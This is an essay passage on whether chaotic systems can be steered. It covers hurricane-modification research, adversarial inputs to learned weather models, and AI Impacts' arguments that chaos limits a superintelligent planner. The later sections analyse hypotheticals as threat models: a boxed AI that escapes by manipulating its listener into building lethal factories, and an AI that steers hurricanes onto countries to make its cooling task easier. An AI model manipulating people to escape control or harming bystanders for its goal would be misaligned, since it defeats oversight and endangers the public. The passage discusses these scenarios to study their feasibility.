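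Andrew's track hardly changed, even though a route between Key West and Cuba would have scored better on the property map. Hoffman's group concluded that weakening the storm was easier than steering it against the winds that carried it.

Henderson, Grassotti and colleagues acknowledged in *A 4D‐Var study on the potential of weather control* (2005) that the changes also took a great deal of energy. In a similar Iniki experiment, the energy came to about 3% of what US nuclear power stations produced in a year. One of Hoffman's orbiting stations would need more than five months to deliver that much. Even small temperature changes can take this much energy because air is heavy. The same energy would warm all the air above a square 90 km on a side by only about 1°C. In preliminary experiments, halving the distance between grid points more than halved the energy required. If that continued through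 five more halvings, the energy would fall to less than a thirtieth, but nobody has shown that it would.

### Project STORMFURY

The US government had already tried to weaken real hurricanes. Between 1962 and 1983, Project STORMFURY sent aircraft to drop silver iodide into clouds just outside the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around a hurricane's calm centre. The researchers expected the silver iodide to freeze water that was still liquid below its freezing point, strengthening the outer clouds until they formed a new, wider eyewall. The winds would then slow, as a spinning skater does when she stretches out her arms.

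According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, the project seeded four hurricanes on eight days. On four of those days, the winds fell by 10 to 30%. The researchers attributed the lack of response on the other four days to faulty seeding or unsuitable storms.

NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* summarizes the two findings that discredited these results. Hurricanes contain plenty of natural ice and very little supercooled water, so silver iodide has little to freeze. Intense hurricanes also often replace their eyewalls naturally. The Christian Science Monitor's *The rise and fall of Project Stormfury* quotes the scientists who evaluated the project in 1985 as saying the expected results were "often indistinguishable from naturally occurring intensity changes".

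STORMFURY lacked a reliable reference distribution. If untreated hurricanes weaken this much on half of all days, four successes in eight is the expected result without treatment. If they do so on only one day in ten, and the days are independent, four or more successes would occur without treatment in only about one in 200 such series. Senesac writes in *Almost Science Fiction*, a history of the project, that proving the method would have taken several hundred experiments. Suitable storms were rare, partly because the project accepted only hurricanes with less than a 10% chance of reaching land within a day.

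An earlier project had shown why such caution was necessary. In 1947 it dropped dry ice into a hurricane heading out to sea, and the storm turned round and hit Savannah, Georgia. Many people blamed the seeding. Even if they were right, the seeding had influenced the hurricane without steering it, because nobody was aiming at Savannah.

### Turning Fiona

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) returned to simulated hurricanes with a much more powerful search. A gray swan is an extreme event that could plausibly happen but hasn't yet. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy made a westward turn unique in the records and struck the US East Coast. Hakim and Agrawal looked for small changes to the weather that would have made ordinary hurricanes do the same. Their main example was Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic to Nova Scotia in September 2022.

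They scored each simulation with a loss function, a number that falls as the result gets closer to the goal:

J = (h − g)² + a × C + b × N

Here h is the height at which the pressure equals 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) near Sandy's landfall point at the end of the forecast. In a deep storm, this height is below sea level. The target g is −1,000 metres, which corresponds to a sea-level pressure of roughly 885 hPa. None of the simulated storms had a pressure that low, so deepening them further always brought h closer to g.

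The other two terms keep the solution realistic. C is the average squared change to the starting state, and its weight, a, sets how heavily it counts against the solution. N measures how much the simulated atmosphere changes in its first hour. Without N, the search fills the starting state with noise that dies away almost at once.

Hakim and Agrawal minimized J by gradient descent, the same method used to find the square root of two. Vonich and Hakim also used it to tune GraphCast's starting states. After each 48-hour forecast, the software uses the chain rule from calculus to work backward through every step and find which small changes to the starting values would lower J.

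This requires a differentiable model, meaning one in which software can calculate the derivative of every step. Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM, which combines conventional equations of air motion with a neural network that supplies the effects of processes the grid can't represent. Conventional models need a separate program to calculate the derivatives. Hoffman's group had used only ten rounds, while Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 on a single graphics processor.

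In the first 200 rounds, Fiona's final position moved west and then southwest, to the target. The later rounds made the storm stronger. In the finished solution, Fiona stays close to its original track for 36 hours and then turns sharply towards the coast. Its central pressure falls by 33 hPa in the last 12 hours, to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. In the control run, which starts from the unaltered weather, Fiona ends near Nova Scotia at 976 hPa.

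Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane. The search weakened a trough, or southward dip in the jet stream, to the west of Fiona and shifted it slightly westward. The trough and the hurricane then circled each other and merged. When Hakim and Agrawal kept only the changes outside the hurricane's region, they still got a storm of 954 hPa in much the same place. Fiona only moved north more slowly when they kept just the changes inside that region.

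The solution also depended on the weight *a*, which set the penalty on the size of the changes. With no penalty, the storm's pressure fell to 896 hPa. When *a* was five times as large, the pressure fell only to 940 hPa, and when it was ten times as large, only to 950 hPa.

### A thousand random changes

Hakim and Agrawal tested whether any change of this size would have done the same by running 1,000 forecasts from randomly altered starting temperatures. They matched the average size of the random changes to that of the chosen ones over part of the Atlantic. No run came close to the chosen solution in position or strength. The random changes affected how far Fiona had travelled along its track more than where the track went.

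If each random change had more than a 0.3% chance of producing the steered storm, 1,000 runs would have had over a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Measured against such changes, the steering therefore supplied at least about 8 bits of optimization. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random changes affected only temperature, while the search could also alter the winds. The gap between the best random run and the chosen one is still very large.

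Hakim and Agrawal then applied the same settings to four other Atlantic hurricanes. All four ended near Sandy's landfall point with a lower central pressure than Sandy's:

| Hurricane | Length of forecast | Final pressure, control run | Final pressure, steered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 2 days | 976 hPa | 919 hPa |
| Lee (2023) | 3 days | 985 hPa | 929 hPa |
| Humberto (2019) | 4 days | 984 hPa | 936 hPa |
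| Maria (2017) | 3 days | 989 hPa | 930 hPa |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 2 days | 986 hPa | 922 hPa |

The changes made these four storms at most 4 hPa deeper at the start, compared with 8 hPa for Fiona. Again, changes to the surrounding weather seemed to matter most.

### A changed storm or a fooled model?

Attackers also use optimization to fool neural networks. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes how to alter a learned weather model's input so that the model predicts a hurricane's arrival too early or too late. This changes the forecast but has no effect on the real hurricane. Fiona's turn might likewise come from a quirk of NeuralGCM that the search exploited.

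Hakim and Agrawal tested this by giving the same starting state to two finer versions of NeuralGCM, whose neural networks were trained separately. The storm reached 927 hPa in one and 929 hPa in the other, and ended within one grid cell of its position in the coarse model. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the coarse version, although a cell is about 300 km from north to south and all three versions share the same basic design. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) runs a similar search through a different learned model, FuXi, and removes all detail finer than about 200 km from the gradient. Nobody has run the altered Fiona in a detailed conventional model.

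The trough in the steered forecast is also near the limit of what people have observed. Its coldest air, about 5.5 km up, was −22°C shortly before the storm deepened. Weather balloons from Wallops Island, Virginia, had never measured air colder than −21°C at that level on that date and hour in records going back to 1963. Hakim and Agrawal stress that they don't know how probable their storms are.

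The most serious weakness is that the coarse model can't represent a hurricane's core. The real Fiona's central pressure stayed at about 930 to 935 hPa throughout the two days, while the control run's was 976 to 990 hPa. The drop from 976 to 919 hPa is a difference between two simulations, and the real Fiona was almost as deep as the steered one. Hakim and Agrawal also warn that the surrounding weather may have seemed so important only because the model could hardly represent the hurricane.

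### A hotter heatwave

The same approach works for heat. Whittaker and Di Luca (2026), in *Constructing extreme heatwave storylines with differentiable climate models*, applied it to the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, when the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6°C. They started NeuralGCM eight days before the peak and searched for small changes that would raise the average temperature over the last five days of an 11-day forecast.

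For comparison, they ran 75 forecasts in which the model added random variations to its learned physics as it ran. After 75 rounds of gradient descent, which took about as much computing, the heatwave was 3.7°C more intense than in the most extreme random forecast. The chosen changes were no larger than the random variations. They altered the starting temperature by at most 5.0°C at any point, while the random forecasts differed from their average by up to 7.6°C. A search on a finer grid also produced a more intense heatwave than any of the random forecasts.

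However, the regional average temperature peaked at 38.9°C in the steered heatwave and at nearly 40°C in the real one. The search produced a heatwave far more extreme than those in the model's random forecasts, but NeuralGCM underestimates such heat, partly because it leaves out the effect of dry soil. The steered heatwave lasted longer than the real one because the loss function counted all five days equally.

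### Steering without correction

In all these experiments, the outcome depends on the changes, and the researchers named their targets beforehand. The random runs show that this is steering, because they allowed a similar amount of influence but did not reach the target.

Researchers can choose another target by editing the loss function, without changing the model. Hakim and Agrawal used only one location, so their five hurricanes vary the starting state but not the target. Hoffman's group tried different goals and found that they could move Iniki but only weaken Andrew. Time also limits the choice of target. When Hakim and Agrawal began 12 hours before the deadline instead of 48, they couldn't turn Fiona. The search produced a separate storm at the target, and Fiona continued on nearly its original track.

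Nobody corrects the simulated weather once the forecast begins, whereas the controller in the experiments with Lorenz's models measured and pushed repeatedly. It is unclear whether a steered hurricane would still reach the chosen coast after a disturbance. Most random changes did little to Fiona's track, because few of the ways to alter an atmosphere affect any one storm much. Random errors might therefore do little to the steered track too. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) similarly found that Florence still headed in roughly the right direction in another learned model's forecast after 50% random noise was added.

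But Hakim and Agrawal added their random changes to the original weather, not to the steered version, which may be more sensitive to such changes because the hurricane has to meet the trough at the right moment. Real errors are also more harmful than random noise, because errors that grow in one forecast carry over into the starting state of the next.

The researchers know the model's starting state exactly because they set it themselves, whereas forecasters never know the real atmosphere's state exactly. Hoffman and colleagues proposed using the same kind of search to give warnings. If a change smaller than the forecasters' uncertainty would produce a disaster, they can't rule the disaster out. That uncertainty also makes steering a real hurricane harder, because the estimate of the starting state may already contain an unnoticed error of that size, which may cancel the effect of the deliberate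 change.

### What the real atmosphere would require

To turn a real hurricane, someone would first need a way to make the changes the search found, which altered winds and temperatures over a vast area, at every height and in a single instant. Kuroki and colleagues point out that anything people could realistically do to the atmosphere is local, weak and intermittent. Hoffman's group suggested searching only among feasible actions, such as patterns of heating over several hours. The search would then have to find a plan that still brought the storm to the target and used an amount of energy people could supply, and nobody has shown that such a plan exists.

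A real operator would also need an accurate forecast of the weather at the time of acting, because they would have to calculate the changes beforehand. Hakim and Agrawal, by contrast, started from a reconstruction of past weather. Acting earlier allows smaller changes but requires a longer forecast. Hoffman and colleagues thought a solution might be to alter the large-scale winds several days ahead, rather than the hurricane itself, since those winds are more predictable and largely determine where hurricanes go. The trough's importance in Fiona's case supports their idea, if the trough is also important in models that can represent a hurricane's core.

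The model would have to correctly predict both the untouched weather and the effects of the changes. Even then, one intervention would probably not be enough. Andrew's winds recovered within two hours, so the operator would need to keep measuring the storm and making new changes. They would also have to decide what to aim for. Hoffman's group gave the example of a hurricane that threatens New Orleans but would bring rain to farmers in the Midwest.

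Finally, to avoid STORMFURY's mistake, the operator would need to know what the hurricane would probably have done without intervention. Hoffman's group proposed first testing probability forecasts on untreated clouds, then comparing treated clouds with their forecasts. They thought forecasts might be good enough within 10 to 20 years to begin experiments on hurricanes, using aircraft contrails or oil films on the sea. About two decades later, in September 2026, Kuroki and colleagues described influencing extreme weather as still "far from operational practice".

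## A very capable planner at a pinball table

Hoffman's group hoped that better forecasts would one day let people steer hurricanes. Some stories about superintelligence assume far greater foresight. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts, retells one that they had heard but never found in writing. People keep a superintelligent AI locked in a box and talk to it. It makes a remark that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person they meet. This starts a series of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone.

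Heninger and Johnson answer that no intelligence could carry out such a plan. At some point, an event will depend on a chaotic system, and the AI can't predict what happens after that. Its remark would influence the future, as a butterfly's flap does, but the AI could not tell which remark would lead to the factories.

They acknowledge that few people base their worries about AI on this story. They argue more broadly that chaos limits how good any planner can become at certain tasks. They compare three games. Almost everyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. In chess, people fall far short of the best possible play, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, however intelligent they are.

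### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated this limit for three round disks near the top of a table. He assumed a flat, frictionless table and a ball that never loses speed. The player launches the ball and wants it to bounce among the disks for as long as possible.

Let R be the radius of each disk and L the shortest distance between two disks. Suppose the ball travels along a line that passes a distance b from a disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where

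b = R sin θ

A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side, hits at a slightly different angle. The difference is

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the two paths then spread apart at an angle of 2dθ. After travelling a distance L, they are about 2L × dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this gap is at least

(2L/R) × db

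With Heninger's figures of 2 cm for R and 5 cm for L, each bounce multiplies an error by at least five. An error of 0.1 mm grows to 0.5 mm after one bounce, 2.5 mm after two, 12.5 mm after three and 62.5 mm after four. Once the error is larger than a disk's radius, a ball that should have hit the centre of the disk may miss it.

| Error at launch | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
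| 0.1 mm | 4 |
| 0.001 mm | 7 |
| 0.0000001 mm, about the size of an atom | 12 |

A launch a thousand times more accurate therefore adds only about four bounces.

Heninger's estimate overstates how many bounces the player can predict because it ignores errors in the ball's direction, which also grow. If we include them for a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks, each bounce soon multiplies the error by about 6.9, and an atom-sized error reaches 2 cm after 10 bounces.

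However, Heninger sets the smallest possible error too high. He treats the size of an atom as a limit set by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more precisely an object has a position, the less precisely it has a velocity, but the limit is much smaller for something as heavy as a pinball. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) gives a formula for how many collisions it takes for quantum uncertainty to determine what a ball hits next. For an ordinary game of billiards, where the balls travel further between collisions, the formula gives 8 collisions. For an 80-gram pinball moving at 1 metre per second between Heninger's disks, it gives a starting uncertainty of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, millions of times smaller than an atom, and a limit of about 20 bounces. A real player would run into other problems long before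 that, such as tiny bumps on the ball and the disks.

Whether the limit is 10, 12 or 20 bounces makes little difference to the argument. A quantum calculation would not remove the limit. Heninger argues that the ball's quantum wave spreads as fast as ordinary errors grow, so the calculation would eventually give the ball some chance of being almost anywhere on the table.

Such systems respond to almost anything. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (Palmer, 2025) repeats the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe would make a billiard ball's direction completely uncertain after about 50 collisions. Despite this influence, nobody could aim the ball by moving the electron.

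A player with an accurate launcher can aim, but only for a few bounces. After each bounce, the ball can go to either of the other two disks, so choosing the next disk is a one-bit choice. But each bounce uses up at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of the launch's accuracy. The remaining 1.3 bits are needed to keep the ball from escaping between the disks.

### One launch or many nudges

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything and all the forces at work, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make the general argument that chaos would prevent such an intelligence from doing this if its knowledge of the present were less than exact.

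In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader replied that we could just as well call chaotic systems steerable, because somebody who knows a system's rules and present state can send it to a chosen future state with an arbitrarily weak influence. The answer was that if people can't predict a system in practice, they don't know its rules and state well enough to steer it either, so no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it.

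The reader argued that if one can influence a chaotic system even slightly, some finite accuracy is enough to control it as far ahead as one likes. This could mean control by a single push, as in the doubling map, where each extra step required more accuracy, or by repeated corrections, as with the magnetic ribbon, where modest accuracy was enough.

Suppose the pinball player can nudge the ball between bounces, perhaps with a magnet under the table. After each bounce, she measures the ball's position to within 0.1 mm, about a million times the width of an atom, and moves it back towards the path she wants. If we ignore errors in direction, as Heninger did, this leaves the ball at most 0.1 mm off its path, and the next bounce increases the error to at most 0.5 mm. She never has to move the ball more than 0.6 mm, and it stays within 0.5 mm of her path for as long as she keeps correcting it.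 If she instead launched the ball to within the width of an atom and then left it alone, she would lose control after about 12 bounces.

The player with the magnet never predicts the uncontrolled ball more than one bounce ahead. Yet she can say where it will be after a thousand bounces, because she will have kept it on course. Each nudge is limited by what she can predict, since she has to know what the ball will do until she can next correct it. But she can keep controlling the ball beyond the point where its uncontrolled path becomes unpredictable. To do this, she needs a steady supply of information, as the ribbon's controller does.

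She could also measure less often and push harder. If she corrects the ball after every second bounce, she needs nudges of up to 2.6 mm, and after every third, up to 12.6 mm. If she waits for four, the ball may already have missed a disk. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* made the general point that fast control, good prediction and strong interventions can substitute for one another. The commenter's example was a fusion reactor, where simple but very fast controllers keep the hot, turbulent gas from escaping.

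AI Impacts accepts that people can control chaotic systems in this way. It describes the weather as partly controllable, but says that anyone controlling it would have to adjust their inputs daily to keep up with the growing uncertainty. Its example is cloud seeding, which is not very encouraging after Project STORMFURY, and daily adjustments would not help if the seeding had no effect. But AI Impacts is right that control requires repeated adjustment, and the AI in the story doesn't meet that requirement because it makes one remark and never corrects the events that follow.

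The single launch and the repeated nudges have the same answer to only one of the five questions: in both cases, the ball's path depends on what the player does. With a launch accurate to 0.1 mm, she can choose a target about three bounces ahead and pick among the few sequences of disks the ball could hit on the way. A small knock to the table would spoil her aim, and she needs all her information before she lets go. With nudges, she can choose a path of any length and change her mind halfway through. She can also recover from any knock her magnet is strong enough to correct, but she needs a new measurement every bounce or two.

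Other people make the AI's task harder still, because they are controllers too. Another commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that someone with a faster feedback loop can cancel a planner's small push, and needs much less intelligence to do so than the planner needed to choose it. The same commenter said such a push is likely to last only if it sets off something that repairs itself and keeps heading for the planner's goal, as the short message that starts a self-sustaining process does. A remark that persuaded its listener to build the factories would do this, because the listener would deal with problems as they arose. AI Impacts' objection works against the story as told, in which nobody along the way is trying to bring about the result.

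### Predicting the listener

To choose its remark, the AI would also have to predict how the listener will react. It might simulate the listener's brain and test thousands of remarks on the simulation. AI Impacts argues that this can't work wherever the brain is chaotic, because even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second.

The evidence for chaos in the brain is mixed. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments in which single neurons and small networks were sometimes chaotic and sometimes not. Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical activity in the whole brain is chaotic or merely noisy. During an epileptic seizure, this activity is clearly chaotic. Small differences in it double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so they grow about a thousandfold in 3 to 5 seconds.

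But persuading people rarely requires predicting their neurons. AI Impacts grants that some human behaviour is predictable, and one commenter objected that ordinary people manipulate one another all the time. The man who wrote to his friend about the station clock needed to know her habits, and a fraudster who writes to a million strangers needs only a rough idea of how many will reply. Chaos in the brain is a much better argument against the remark in the story, because the remark's effect depends on a slight change in someone's tone of voice.

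AI Impacts also doubts that an outsider could completely control a chaotic brain. It says the controller must make corrections of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and make them before those disturbances grow too large. If the disturbances begin with the motion of atoms inside the brain, the controller would have to make atom-sized corrections there.

This is too strict if the controller can tolerate small errors. The ribbon's controller corrected only measurable deviations, not the motion of individual atoms. Similarly, a person can notice that a listener is losing interest and change the subject without knowing which neurons were responsible.

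One of AI Impacts' examples shows that an outside signal can make chaotic neurons behave regularly. Neurons in the part of a rabbit's brain that first processes smells normally fire chaotically. When the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, their firing becomes periodic and seems to follow one of the unstable orbits already present in the chaotic motion, as the ribbon did. Making the firing periodic is still far from controlling what the rabbit does.

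### Keeping the ball away from the disks

Heninger explains that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, the two small bats at the bottom of the table, and aim it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. They don't try to predict a dozen bounces, and they avoid the chaotic parts of the table because a ball coming out of them might fall between the flippers and be lost. Heninger finds the result "a pretty boring game" and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring back the chaos.

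Many readers thought this undermined his conclusion. He had written that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently, and then described a strategy that does. A reviewer of *You can't predict a game of pinball* accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion, quoting the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. Even if that is an exaggeration, the calculation limits only how far ahead a player can predict a ball among the disks, not how many points she can score elsewhere.

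A planner can also change the table. Commenters suggested adding flippers, guiding the ball by hand, or opening the machine and reprogramming its score. The later essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. It can swing chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright and stay there. The operator doesn't need to measure or predict anything, because the vibration removes the chaos.

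Designers already reject some plans because of chaos. In a discussion of a post by Van Nostrand and Altair on the uses of chaos theory, a commenter described a program that evolved designs for trebuchets, a kind of medieval catapult. Its best design was very efficient, but it depended on precise timing after several swings of a double pendulum, so the commenter knew that nobody could build it. A superintelligent planner could reject the single-remark plan for the same reason and look for a less delicate one.

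Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails and planners have to rely on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replied that finding good rules of thumb is difficult too. It thinks that chaos reduces the benefit of additional intelligence but doesn't eliminate that benefit. It also doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence.

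*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos often prove too much. If planning required predicting chaotic systems, humans couldn't plan either. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage over us, one would have to show that we have already found nearly all the predictable parts of the world, and that there is no way around the rest. AI Impacts does not claim this, and it concedes that people can sometimes remove chaos from a system, make it irrelevant or control it, and that one has to check each system separately.

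### Hurricanes by accident and on purpose

Chaos also causes difficulties for researchers who want an AI to do its job without changing much else. Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a list of situations for checking penalties on an AI's side effects, includes one about "chaotic hurricanes". An AI has to cool a data centre, and whatever it does will disturb the air, causing some hurricanes and preventing about as many others. It could cool the building in the ordinary way, or direct hurricanes at industrial countries so that they emit less greenhouse gas and the building becomes easier to cool. A penalty based on the total number of hurricanes would be about the same for both plans, and a penalty on every change to the weather would rule out any action at all. *Low impact*, an entry on the website Arbital, describes a related danger: if every action moves all the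 air in the atmosphere anyway, an AI might as well move it to wherever suits its goal. One remedy would be to penalize changes in the probability of a hurricane at each place. Ordinary cooling would leave these probabilities about the same, but directing hurricanes at particular countries would raise them there. The probabilities must be based on everything the AI knows, because a forecaster who knows less couldn't distinguish a carefully aimed push from a random one.
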